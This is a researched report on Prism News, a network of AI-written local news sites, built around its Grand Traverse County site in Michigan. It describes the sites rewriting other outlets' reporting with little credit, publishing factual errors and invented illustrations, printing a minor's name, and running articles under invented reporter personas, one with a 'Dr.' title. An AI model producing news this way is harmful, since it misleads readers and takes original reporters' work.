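# Prism News in Michigan: AI-generated local news sites built on other outlets' reporting

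## Local news in Michigan and the websites that imitate it

Prism News was a network of more than 200 websites that published articles written by an AI system instead of reporters. In July 2026, the northern Michigan station Interlochen Public Radio (IPR) described Prism's site for Grand Traverse County in *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting*. The site ran two to six local stories a day under the names of nearly 40 journalists who were not human. The system rewrote stories that other outlets had already published. Prism had one other local site in Michigan, for Iron County. The whole network went offline in mid-August.

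Prism's owners said they built it for places that had lost their local news. That was a poor description of Grand Traverse County, whose main town, Traverse City, is the centre of the news business in northern Michigan, but it was closer to the truth in Iron County.

### Who reports in the two counties

The Traverse City Record-Eagle still prints a daily edition. Report for America, a programme that places journalists in local newsrooms, lists it as northern Michigan's largest news outlet, with a downtown newsroom and a core area of five counties. IPR, the station that exposed Prism's site, covers the same area on the radio and online, so it was also one of the site's competitors. The television station WPBN publishes its stories online as UpNorthLive, and Prism's site ran a rewritten version of one about a young chicken farmer. 910 Media Group, another local company, published pictures of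 the flooding in Traverse City in April 2026.

Coverage is thinner elsewhere in the region. Elizabeth Jensen, a former public editor of NPR, worked with Interlochen Public Radio (2024) to send a survey to about 50 news outlets in 23 northern counties. According to Second Wave Media's *Supporting and strengthening local news*, the outlets had about 115 editorial staff, down from 142 three years earlier. They had lost at least 34 reporting and editing jobs and added eight, mostly in public radio and at digital outlets. Most of the losses were at outlets that monitor local government outside Grand Traverse County and neighbouring Leelanau County, and the Traverse City area still had plenty of reporting for imitator websites to rewrite.

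Iron County, in the Upper Peninsula on the Wisconsin border, has far less local news. Its own paper is the weekly Iron County Reporter, which as of 2024 came out on Wednesdays and reached a little over 2,400 homes. Its publisher also mailed a free shopper's guide to more than 11,000. A Wisconsin company, Multi Media Channels, bought both titles from their longtime owner. Its chief executive, Patrick Wood, told readers the focus would be on "hyper-local news". The Iron Mountain Daily News, the daily in neighboring Dickinson County, also provides some coverage. In June 2026 it carried an item on a new scanner at the hospital in Iron River.

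### Whether either county is a news desert

The Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University publishes the standard count of local outlets in its annual report on the state of local news. Its researchers call a county a news desert if it has no source of professional, locally based news. They found 238 such counties in the newest edition, 26 more than the year before, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). That is the largest one-year rise in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026). Newspapers were closing at a rate of about three a week, and traffic to local newspapers' websites had dropped by half, according to the school's press release in Editor and Publisher (2026). More than two newspapers closed for each new outlet that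 launched, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026).

Prism's launch announcement used the previous year's figures of 213 counties with no outlet and 1,524 with only one. (The full report, Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), has 212 and 1,525, which fits the later rise of 26.) The announcement also said that roughly 50 million Americans live in a news desert, which is right only if the term includes counties with one outlet. The Courier-Herald, a newspaper that reported the same findings, used that wider meaning when it called more than half of the country's counties news deserts and counted 50 million people with little or no local reporting. Most of those people do have an outlet, usually a weekly paper.

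Only two Michigan counties, Eaton and Keweenaw, met the strict definition of a news desert in the 2025 report because they had no outlet. Another 39 had one, according to WCMU's *39 of Michigan's 83 counties have limited access to local news* (2025), which took its figures from the report. Neither of Prism's counties was a news desert in that count or on the longer 2023 list. Axios' *Michigan's shrinking local news industry* (2023) named six counties from the 2023 list, including Antrim and Kalkaska, which both border Grand Traverse. Iron County has one weekly and may well be among the 39, though WCMU did not name them. Grand Traverse County has a daily newspaper and a public radio newsroom, and Medill's researchers count both kinds of outlet.

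These figures are less precise than they look. A regional outlet counts only in the county where it has its office, as Axios' *Mapped* (2024) explained in a piece on Minnesota. The Record-Eagle covers five counties but would add to the total of only one, and the daily in Iron Mountain would add nothing to Iron County's total. Until 2026 the researchers also left out commercial television, which is a real part of the news supply in Traverse City. The count can also miss small papers. Axios' reporters found a print-only weekly, the Missaukee Sentinel, in one of the six Michigan counties that supposedly had no local news source.

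However, an outlet can still be counted long after most of its reporters have gone. Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, used Medill's data to report that the state had lost 42% of its newspapers in 20 years and 65% of its newspaper jobs between 2013 and 2023. The loss of jobs probably matters more, because someone has to attend meetings, or at least request records, to keep watch on local officials. Eric Freedman, a journalism professor at Michigan State University, told WCMU of research showing that these officials sometimes act questionably or illegally when nobody is watching them.

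### Rewriting the news, and the name "pink slime"

Journalists use "original reporting" to mean gathering facts first-hand, by interviewing people, attending meetings, obtaining records or testing things. Aggregation means summarising or linking to what others have published, with or without credit. Ordinary newspapers do some aggregation every day, and readers often find it useful when the sources are credited.

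Scraping and language models make aggregation cheap. In scraping, a program automatically visits web pages and saves their text or pictures. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, summarise and rewrite. It can retell a scraped article in new words within seconds. The new version may be shorter or easier to read, but its local facts all come from someone else's reporting, and the model may introduce errors.

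Critics use the derogatory term "pink slime" for websites that look like local news but exist for some other purpose. The term comes from a meat by-product that the beef industry used as filler. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told IPR that a pink slime site is one "run purely for cheap advertising dollars or to spread political misinformation". NewsGuard (2024), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a narrower definition that covers sites posing as neutral local outlets while backed by partisan groups or hostile governments. Prism relied on advertising revenue, and IPR saw no sign that it was spreading political material, so it fit Mahadevan's definition but, on that evidence, not NewsGuard's.

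### The Metric Media sites of 2019

Michigan's earlier imitation news sites were political. In October 2019 Carol Thompson, a reporter at the Lansing State Journal, came across new websites with names like Lansing Sun, Ann Arbor Times, Thumb Reporter and UP Gazette. Nieman Lab, Harvard's publication on the news business, reported that there were almost 40 of them. They had the usual local news sections, such as local government, schools and real estate. Matt Grossmann, who runs a policy research institute at Michigan State University, just outside Lansing, first heard of the Lansing Sun when he saw it in his Facebook feed, according to The New York Times' *Mimicking Local News, a Network of Michigan Websites Pushes Politics* (2019).

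The sites' "About us" pages named Metric Media LLC as the publisher, but their privacy policies named another company, Locality Labs LLC of Delaware, as the operator. Locality Labs had links to local sites in Illinois and Maryland and to business sites in nearly every state. Thompson's article, which the Illinois political blog Capitol Fax (2019) quoted at length, also looked at Metric Media's chief executive, Bradley Cameron, whose online biography said that national conservative leaders had retained him to respond to "government targeting of their operations and initiatives". Metric Media was only months old. NewsGuard's *Metric Media Network* dates the company to March 2019, based on Texas business records.

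According to NewsGuard, algorithms created much of the content, and a good deal of the rest was aggregation. Michigan Capitol Confidential observed in *Legacy Media, Journalism Prof Question Mystery News Site* that the sites seemed to do little original reporting and mostly aggregated other outlets' work. It knew this firsthand because the Lansing Sun had essentially repeated one of its stories, though with full attribution. Capitol Confidential belongs to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, so it had no obvious political reason to criticize the sites.

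The sites had a conservative slant that they did not disclose, though it could be quite mild. MediaPost's *Politically driven websites fill news void* gives the example of a voter fraud story on one of the sites, the Great Lakes Wire. The story cited a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but included no opposing view or impartial source. Grossmann thought that many articles on the Lansing Sun leaned right. A reader who came for school news would have had trouble noticing the slant. That was the main complaint against the sites, because people are less wary of a local paper than of a campaign advertisement.

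*Hundreds of pink slime local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, traced links between at least 450 websites, including the Michigan ones. It also reported that some sites dating from 2015 and 2016 had reached the first page of Google's results, just below the official pages of local governments. The Duke University study *Local Journalism Without Journalists* (2022) reported that Metric Media had launched more than 1,000 sites and planned another 15,000. IPR's article gives a figure of about 1,200 sites and says the network used them to attack opponents, promote right-wing candidates and serve advocacy groups and corporate clients.

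Metric Media publicly explained that it wanted to "fill the void in local communities". Prism's owners made much the same case seven years later, with more recent figures.

### Did fake sites outnumber real ones in 2024?

According to IPR's article, pink slime sites "officially outnumbered real local news organizations" as of 2024. Many outlets have printed some version of this claim, which goes back to NewsGuard's release of June 11, 2024. NewsGuard made a much narrower comparison, between the 1,265 pink slime sites its analysts had identified in the United States and 1,213 *daily* newspapers, a figure from Medill's report of the year before.

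Medill's 2024 report counted just under 5,600 American newspapers, 80% of them weeklies (Public News Service, 2024). For 2025, Medill's researchers also counted more than 2,500 other local news outlets (Deseret News, 2025).

| What the researchers counted | Number in the US | Year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink slime sites | 1,265 | 2024 | NewsGuard |
| Daily newspapers | 1,213 | 2023 | NewsGuard |
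| All newspapers, daily and weekly | just under 5,600 | 2024 | Public News Service |
| Local digital news sites, stand-alone and in networks | 1,540 | 2025 | Deseret News |
| Ethnic and foreign-language outlets | 650 | 2025 | Deseret News |
| Public broadcasters | 340 | 2025 | Deseret News |

The claim is true of dailies but not of local news organisations in general, since newspapers alone outnumbered the pink slime sites by more than four to one.

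News coverage soon dropped the word "daily" from the comparison between fake local news sites and newspapers. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) kept it. A day later, Agence France-Presse's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) left it out and gave 1,213 as the number of local newspaper websites in the country. By the following week, *In US, fake news websites now outnumber real local media sites* (2024), from USAGM, the federal agency that oversees Voice of America, had widened the claim to all local media. NewsGuard was partly responsible, because its release opened by saying that a website purporting to cover local news was now more likely than not to be fake. If the comparison had included all newspapers, but no other local outlets, the chance of picking a fake site at random would have been about 18%. Even that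 figure is a poor guide to what people read, since it counts a site with no visitors the same as a busy one.

NewsGuard linked 167 of the 1,265 sites to John Mark Dougan, a former American law enforcement officer who had fled to Moscow. The rest had conservative or left-leaning backers, and Agence France-Presse named Courier Newsroom and States Newsroom alongside Metric Media. Axios found that 45% of the sites targeted swing states, and Michigan was among the most frequent targets. The count covered political operations in an election year, so it would not have included a network like Prism's, which sells advertising and does not promote a candidate.

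## How the Grand Traverse County site made its articles, and what it got wrong

At two to six local stories a day, the Grand Traverse site would have published 60 to 180 articles a month. Interlochen Public Radio (IPR) reported that the site appeared in the spring of 2026. It was probably running some weeks before the network's official launch on 26 May, since it carried a story on the April flooding in Traverse City. In the launch announcement, the parent company, Prism Media (2026), already claimed hundreds of thousands of visitors across the network. The stories IPR came across covered ordinary subjects for a small local paper: a recall petition against the county's prosecuting attorney, a bravery award, a new deputy city manager, and a young man who raises chickens.

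Much less is known about the Iron County site. Its own Facebook page carried links to its articles and other short posts for months. Prism had cleared that page and the Grand Traverse one by 17 August, according to *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news* (Howard, 2026). Maxwell Howard, the IPR reporter who wrote both of the station's articles on Prism, gave no example of an Iron County story, so it is unclear how many the site ran or where it found them. The system would have had far less to rewrite there than in Traverse City.

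### From a local report to a Prism article

Prism's fullest account of its method is in Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026), a newsletter investigation for which Prism's Daniel Koren answered some questions by email. (IPR called Koren a co-founder, and Spin Class called Koren the head of growth partnerships.) Koren did not describe the system in technical terms. The other evidence is what IPR saw on the site, plus some inference from how such systems usually work.

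The usual design is an agent, which is a language model surrounded by code called a harness. On its own, a language model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, such as searching the web or running code, the harness carries it out. Daniel Graham, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, explained the term "agent" to Hagi in *AI-powered websites summarize, repost local journalism in Harrisonburg and beyond*, a radio report about a separate network called SignalNews.

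For a local news site, the model might first request a search for new stories about Traverse City. The harness would run the search and add the results to the model's input. The model would then request the full text of one result and, once the harness had supplied it, write an article. The harness would pass the article to the publishing software. No step requires a person to read anything. Graham was suggesting how someone could have built SignalNews and did not discuss Prism, but it seems safe to infer that Prism used an agent, because Koren described AI search tools supplying facts to a system that then wrote the article.

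The least documented step is how Prism's system found its stories. In the launch announcement, Prism Media described each publication as organised around the questions its readers were asking, and invited readers to send in tips. IPR reported no Traverse City story that began with a tip. Its examples had all appeared elsewhere first, or at least used someone else's pictures. The sources were UpNorthLive for the farmer and the bravery award, 910 Media Group for the flood, and the business organisation Traverse Connect for the deputy city manager. The system most likely searched for recent local items and picked from the results.

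The next step was gathering the text. Koren wrote that Prism used "licensed AI search tools together with publicly available facts and data". The licence here applies to the search tools, and Spin Class noted that Koren did not mention any licence or permission from the publishers whose work the tools found. Michigan Public's *Stateside* (2026), a radio programme that interviewed Howard after the shutdown, described the method as scraping. Koren's wording does not rule out scraping, but Prism could also have got the contents of news stories without running its own scraper, because a search tool can return the text of a web page or long extracts from it. Either method affects the outlet that reported the story in much the same way.

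Koren also said the system turned the facts into a new article, "often with additional context, a different structure, and a different editorial angle", and chose the angle it determined would be most useful to readers. But according to IPR, the articles on the Grand Traverse site largely summarised other organisations' reporting. Howard called them "slightly-altered" in his August article.

IPR observed that Prism's articles often carried a machine-made picture, labelled as an AI illustration, alongside real photographs from other outlets. Prism credited those outlets only in the photo captions, and not always there. Image-generating software normally works from a written description, but nobody outside the company knows what descriptions Prism's system used, or whether it also gave the software a photograph to work from.

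Prism said on its AI disclosure page that automated quality and moderation checks ran before publication. It did not explain what the checks compared, and IPR could not determine whether they covered the illustrations. When Spin Class asked how Prism's software or staff verified that an article was accurate, Koren would not say.

According to the disclosure page, people supervised the publication as a whole, but "individual articles are not hand-edited before publication". The lack of hand-editing is easy to believe given the company's size. Prism had four employees on LinkedIn and said it covered 84 counties, a figure reported in Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don't always get in the way*. If every county site published at the Grand Traverse rate, Prism would have published about 170 to 500 local stories a day, or between 42 and 126 per employee, not counting the hobby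 and workplace sites. Four people could have watched for complaints and adjusted the software, but they could not have checked the facts in that many articles. The articles appeared under the bylines of AI personas, which were invented reporters with names and biographies.

The last step was posting links to the articles on Facebook, where Howard saw months of them before Prism removed them. The system probably posted them automatically, since a company of four people is unlikely to post by hand for that many sites. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told IPR that people scrolling through social media see little more than a picture and a headline, and cannot tell whether they come from a credible news site. If the post used the AI illustration, an error in it would have reached people who never opened the article.

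### Copied or researched?

According to IPR, the site "copies and rewrites the work of other outlets". Koren rejected a similar description when Spin Class put it to him, writing, "That is not how our system works." He said the system gathered facts about each story from "multiple independent sources" and then wrote a new article from scratch. He was describing the whole network. He had declined IPR's repeated interview requests and had not answered its written questions by the time it published, so there is no response from him on any particular Michigan article.

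The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Koren could fairly call the wording of a rewritten report new, even if all its facts came from one reporter's work. His claim about independent sources matters more, because a second source can confirm or contradict the first. Independence is also a fairly strict standard, since three outlets that have each rewritten the same police press release count as one source.

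IPR traced the details and real farm photographs in the article on Jonah Ezell, the young chicken farmer, to UpNorthLive's report alone. "I never talked to anybody at all from Prism," Ezell told IPR. After reading the article, he called it "really just a summary of a story".

IPR's account is clearly the better one for this example. The article had a single source and added no reporting, and its photographs were copies. It is also hard to see how Koren's method could have worked here. A program could check a newspaper's report of a county commission vote against the agenda, the minutes and perhaps a recording, but what a farmer told a television reporter usually exists only in that reporter's story. If Prism's system had required several independent sources, it would have had to skip the Ezell story.

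IPR did not print the two texts side by side, so its readers could not judge how closely Prism's wording followed UpNorthLive's, and "copies" may be too strong a word for anything except the pictures. Koren's description also fits some other Prism articles better. One that Spin Class examined, about a measles outbreak among Arizona farmworkers, relayed information from the websites of federal and local health agencies. Another, on restaurant pay, seemed to combine several sources, but so badly that Spin Class' writer could not follow it after three readings. When Prism published the name of a minor whom IPR had kept anonymous, Howard's best guess was that the system had found it in public records, which would mean it used sources beyond the original article in at least one Michigan case.

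The system could probably draw on several sources when it found them, but the Ezell article shows that Prism would publish with only one. Readers had no good way to tell which kind of article they were reading, since a photo credit does not show where the facts came from.

### Mistakes in the text

IPR described three articles with factual errors. One put Traverse City in southwest Michigan, when it is in the northwest. Another misstated how much Michigan spends to send children out of state for mental health care. The third gave the wrong reason for the recall petition against Grand Traverse County's prosecuting attorney. IPR did not print the faulty passages or the articles that Prism's system had drawn on, so any explanation of how these errors arose is partly guesswork.

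A language model produces text that is likely to follow from its input and from patterns in its training data. It will usually repeat a fact from the source article correctly, but the risk of error is greater when it adds something the source left out. For example, a Traverse City reporter does not need to tell local readers where the city is. A rewritten version might well add the location, which would then come from the model rather than the report. Koren presented added context as a merit of Prism's articles, but the original reporter never checked any of it.

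The mistake is still odd, because Traverse City is well known and a good language model of 2026 would place it in the right part of the state if asked. Prism may have used a cheap model to save money on hundreds of articles a day, or its system may have picked up the error from another web page.

The other two errors seem more likely to have come from condensing the source articles. A figure for public money normally depends on details such as the year, the agency that pays, and whether it is a total or an amount per child. If a rewrite drops or swaps one of these, the statement becomes false even though the number is correct. An article about a recall is likely to include the petition's stated grounds, older complaints about the official, and the official's reply, and a short summary can easily present one of the older complaints as the reason for the recall. Human reporters make such mistakes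 too, but they can check by reading the petition, which under Michigan law must state its reasons, or by calling the person who filed it.

A program can compare a new article with its source and flag any figure or place name that the source does not contain. This check might well have caught the wrong spending figure, provided the source had the right one. It would have helped less with the recall petition if the source contained both the true reason and the false one. It also cannot detect the original reporter's mistakes or facts that have changed since the source was published.

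Zachary Metzger, who directs Medill's count of local news outlets, described another weakness to Straight Arrow News when discussing Prism's coverage of Gallup, New Mexico. He said that where little local reporting exists, a system of this kind will draw on articles that are years old, and it "doesn't have the knowledge to know" how old they are. Traverse City has new local reporting every day, and none of the three errors IPR described there involved old news presented as new.

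Prism had warned readers on its disclosure page that "names can be misspelled, dates can be misordered, and context can be missed". These are fairly small errors, and a reader who saw the warning would hardly expect a false reason for a recall, which could change how someone votes on an elected prosecutor.

### Mistakes in the pictures

Many of the illustrations showed people and places incorrectly, according to IPR, and these errors were often cruder than the ones in the text. The worst, in a story on local flooding, showed sheriff's deputies rescuing people in a life raft, which never happened. IPR also published Prism's illustration of the April flood in Traverse City next to a real photograph by 910 Media Group. Prism's article had no image except the illustration, so its readers had no photograph to compare it with.

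Other illustrations showed real people as members of a different race. IPR did not specify which ones, but it printed two more pairs of pictures for comparison. One pair showed two men who had received a Medal of Valor from the Michigan Sheriffs' Association for helping to catch the suspect in a 2025 stabbing at a Walmart in Garfield Township. The other showed the deputy city manager Traverse City appointed in July 2026. Prism's article on that appointment carried both the illustration and the real photograph.

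Ezell's picture was a milder case. It showed him sitting on a hill above his chickens at sunset. "It almost passes," he told IPR, but it was not his farm, and he had no structures like those in the picture. What bothered him most was the pictured chicken tractor, a pen that farmers move from one patch of grass to the next. It was much too big, and he thought it could make people believe his business was far larger than it was.

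These are all errors one would expect from software that draws from a description alone. Given a description such as "a young farmer watching his chickens in northern Michigan", the software has to fill the whole frame, so it adds details typical of the pictures in its training data, such as a hill, a sunset or a large pen. A name and a job title contain almost no information about what a person looks like, so the software defaults to the most likely skin colour, age and build. Pictures of floods often include rescues, which probably explains the life raft.

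A reference photograph would have prevented much of this, because image software can start from a photograph and keep the face or building in it. Prism's system had such photographs in several of these cases, since the articles reproduced them. Either it did not pass them to the image software or the software followed them only loosely. Prism could also have left out the illustrations. The drawing of the deputy city manager added no information to the photograph, and the drawing of the flood misinformed readers.

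Text errors are also easier for a program to find than errors in pictures. It can check a place name or a sum of money against the source article, but nothing in an article about a flood states that there was no life raft. To catch that error, someone who knew what had happened would have needed to look at the picture, and by Prism's own account nobody edited individual articles before publication.

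### Corrections

IPR sent Prism corrections to several local stories, and Prism made them. It is unclear which stories these were, whether Prism replaced any of the illustrations, or whether it told readers that an article had changed. Koren told Spin Class that Prism, like every business, occasionally made mistakes, "and when we become aware of them, we correct them." He would not say how the company became aware of them. Spin Class also asked whether outlets were responsible for reporting errors in Prism's versions of their stories, but got no answer.

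In the one documented round of corrections in Michigan, a reporter at a competing newsroom read Prism's articles, found the mistakes and reported them to Prism. Errors in stories that no journalist read probably stayed up until the site closed.

Koren argued that a system like Prism's has an advantage here, because the solution to any problem "can immediately become a permanent improvement to the system". He said Prism kept adding what he called validation layers. A new rule in the software does apply to every site at once, whereas correcting one newspaper reporter's mistake doesn't teach the rest of the staff anything. But a rule only helps against kinds of error that somebody has already noticed and defined. It would be simple to write a rule that checks the location of Traverse City, but much harder to write one against giving the wrong reason for a recall petition. Koren gave no example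 of a check that Prism had added, or any figures on whether errors had fallen.

Nobody has measured how often the Grand Traverse site was wrong. IPR picked out examples and did not report how many articles it had read to find them. Three faulty articles would be a small share of even one month's output, but the true number may have been much higher, since an outsider can spot an error only by already knowing the facts. Measuring the error rate would require checking a random sample of articles against their sources, which is difficult now that the site is offline.

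### How often AI gets the news wrong

The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from a study of chatbots. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences, and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

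Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy. They also rated whether the cited sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant that the source did not have, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. On each point they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. They did not know which assistant had produced which answer, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part.

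| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's trouble with sources considerably raised the headline figure of 45%; the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem are probably the best comparison with IPR's list of text errors. A significant lack of context affected 14% of all answers, and some answers had both problems. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

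Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of the assistants' answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of those on how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU concluded that the assistants struggled with fast-moving stories, detailed information and complicated timelines involving many people. Two of the errors on Prism's site, the spending figure and the recall petition, seem to fit those categories. The error about Traverse City's location does not, but even the simple question "Where is Elon Musk from?" produced significant issues in 14% of answers.

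These results are already old for this field, because the assistants dated from about a year before Prism's articles and were improving. On the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in the previous round to 37%. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). In July 2026, the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures to argue for enforceable rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so the study's sponsors had a stake in the outcome. The study also included no answers written by people, so it doesn't show how journalists would have scored under the same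 rules.

Prism's task was in one way easier than an assistant's. An assistant has to interpret a question, find sources and decide which of them to rely on. For an article like the one on Ezell's farm, Prism's system started from a finished news story and only needed to retell it. A closer comparison comes from the BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025, in which almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors of their own, as DW reported. Those answers came from still older models, so I would not apply the figure to Prism, but it does show that using a sound article as a source does not by itself keep mistakes out of the new version.

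Prism would probably have done worse than the assistants on sourcing. The EBU's journalists counted an answer with no sources as having a sourcing problem, and Prism's articles credited other outlets only in photo captions, if at all. The EBU tested only text, so its results don't show how often an illustration like the one of the life raft would be wrong.

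## Invented reporters and what readers were told

The Grand Traverse site probably shared its nearly 40 AI personas with every other county's site, since Spin Class put the total for the whole network at around 40. If Prism published 170 to 500 local stories a day, each name would have appeared on an average of roughly four to 12 a day. No human reporter could keep up that pace, but a reader of only one county's site would have had no reason to notice.

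The personas had beats ranging from local politics to jewellery, which two of them covered. They also had made-up life stories, at least one of which included a doctorate.

### "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" on measles

Emily Horne, who writes Spin Class, examined an article by "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" about a measles outbreak among farmworkers in Arizona. The article relayed information from health agencies, listed symptoms to watch for, and described how the disease may have spread among the workers. It had no quotes, links, citations or interviews.

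Horne did not report finding any false statements in the article. Health agencies want people to share their advice, and a short summary with links could have been useful. But the article had no links, so readers could not quickly check whether Prism's version was accurate or still current.

The title "Dr." makes this worse, because many people who see it above a list of measles symptoms will assume that the author is a physician. According to Horne, it stood for a PhD, a research degree that does not qualify anyone to treat patients. Whichever degree they assume, readers will think that someone with training has judged the advice to be sound. Unlike a real doctor, "Dr. Rodriguez" had no record for readers to look up and no job or licence to lose for giving dangerous advice. The system that misstated the reason for a recall petition could also have misstated how long a person with measles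 should stay away from work.

Horne asked Prism how readers would know to be sceptical if its AI published false health information under such a byline, and who would be responsible for any harm. Prism's Daniel Koren pointed to the "AI" badges beside the reporters' names but did not directly answer either question.

### The badge and the disclosure page

Prism disclosed that its reporters were not real. "Next to each name/profile there is an 'AI' mark that is clickable," Koren told Spin Class, and he said it led to an explanation of the AI personas and how Prism used them. Horne's screenshots confirm this much: the badges existed, but they were small. The badges linked to the AI disclosure page, where Prism stated that people supervised the publication but did not hand-edit individual articles. Horne found no such notice on Prism's social media accounts, and she thought the company was much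 more open about AI in its marketing than on individual stories.

Koren's defence has some merit. The badge was beside the name, where a reader with doubts about the author would look first, and Prism did not hide its explanation in the terms of service. But the letters "AI" next to a reporter's name could also mean that the reporter used AI tools, or even that she wrote about AI. The most important fact, that nobody had edited the article, was on another page.

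Horne asked why Prism gave its articles fake credentials and backstories instead of labelling them as AI-generated, and Koren did not address this when answering. A byline such as "Written by Prism's AI system" would have been shorter and clearer than an invented name and biography with a badge that contradicted them.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute had criticised this practice six days before Prism's official launch, in a Poynter (2026) column on Indianapolis newsrooms. Mahadevan said that using AI to mimic a human being deceives people even when the disclosure is very clear, because "someone is still going to think that's a real human being". That must be true of some readers, though nobody knows how many of Prism's were fooled. Mahadevan added that audiences dislike the practice, which may be too sweeping, since the same column says that audience members both loved and hated Rae,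 an AI avatar that presented the news for Black Indy Live.

### Readers on Facebook

Only people who opened an article could see the badge, and many people on Facebook never read past the picture and headline. In Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare*, a survey of 2,062 US adults conducted from 4 to 17 May 2026, 54% said they had got news from social media in the past week, compared with 44% who had got it from news websites or apps.

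A Prism story about a robbery at a Walmart in New Mexico drew about 250 shares and dozens of comments on Facebook, according to Source New Mexico. Most of the commenters complained about security at the store. Some of them may have clicked through and seen the badge, but they could comment or share without doing so.

Prism could easily have put a notice on Facebook, either in each page's description or by having its software add "written by AI" to every post. Koren's argument that the badge was enough is therefore weak when applied to people who saw the stories in a Facebook feed.

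### Telling imitation local news from the real thing

Prism's local sites had the county in their names, which probably made readers more likely to trust them. Peterson, Darr and colleagues, in *Can Americans’ trust in local news be trusted?*, argue that people use an outlet's local orientation as a shortcut for judging its credibility. In their survey experiments, people trusted unfamiliar outlets more when the name contained a local cue, so an imitation site with a local name has an advantage before anyone reads it.

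*Pink slime alert*, Harvey's article in Yale's alumni magazine, describes a study of how people respond to these sites, led by Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca. The researchers showed participants both traditional local news sites and algorithmically produced ones, the kind with names like Detroit City Wire. Some participants first received a tip sheet that told them to check bylines and look for information about the site. Of those who did not get the tip sheet, 46% preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41% of those who did, even though they had used the tips.

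These percentages measure which kind of site people preferred, not how many people were fooled. DeLuca's team wanted to know whether people could tell the two kinds apart, but someone can recognise an automated site and still find it more pleasant to read. Harvey suggests that such sites may appeal because they generally don't need intrusive advertisements. Prism, which relied on advertising, may not have had that advantage. The article does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how meaningful a difference of five percentage points is.

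The tip sheet would have been partly useful against Prism. A reader who checked only for a byline would have found a full name, perhaps with a doctorate, and felt reassured, though clicking on the badge would have revealed the truth within seconds. Because Prism's personas passed the simplest check that media literacy teachers recommend, teachers now also need to advise readers to look for evidence of the reporter outside the site.

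### What AI labels do to trust

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, ran the experiment that comes closest to Prism's situation. They took three articles from HeyWire AI, a California start-up that described its system as fully autonomous. The articles covered the film "Barbie", a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. They recruited 1,483 people in the United States through Prolific, an online survey platform, and each participant read one article from a made-up outlet called Intelligent Press. Each version had a label at the top saying that the outlet had used AI, a list of links to the original articles at the end, both, or neither.

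On a scale from 0 to 10, people who saw no AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 on average, and people who saw one rated it at 5.5. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The label did not significantly change how accurate or fair people thought the article was.

Toff and Simon found that the label reduced trust mainly when the article had no list of sources. Prism could therefore probably have labelled its articles plainly with little harm to its reputation if it had also listed where the facts came from. However, such a list would have shown readers of the chicken farmer's story that UpNorthLive had done the reporting, and some of them might have gone there instead.

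The effect was largest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work, and it disappeared among those who did not trust the news at all. The average effect might be smaller among Americans in general, because the participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than the public, and such people tend to trust the news more. But the measured effect could also be too small, because the name Intelligent Press may have made some participants suspect AI without a label. Of those who saw no label and left a comment, 19% mentioned AI anyway.

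In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether the amount of detail in a notice about AI use matters. They had ChatGPT rewrite articles from mainstream outlets such as the BBC and CNN, either lightly or heavily, and recruited 40 people around a campus to read them in three sessions. Everyone first read articles without a notice. Then one group saw one-line notices, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw longer notices that included a description of what the AI had done, a statement that human editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Participants could also reveal an article's source, and after each session they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

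| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Participants who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Detailed notices lowered trust only for lifestyle articles, and one-line notices did not lower it at all. The overall fall in subscriptions just missed statistical significance. These results are tentative because the final analysis included 34 people. The session without notices also always came first, so some of the change could reflect people getting used to the task.

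The study's exclusions are more relevant to Prism. Prajod and colleagues put the notice at the top of each article and told participants to read it, but six of the 40 still missed or skipped it in at least one session. The researchers excluded those six, leaving a sample of 34. If 15% of people overlook a full sentence in a laboratory after being told to read it, the share who overlooked Prism's badge at home was very likely higher.

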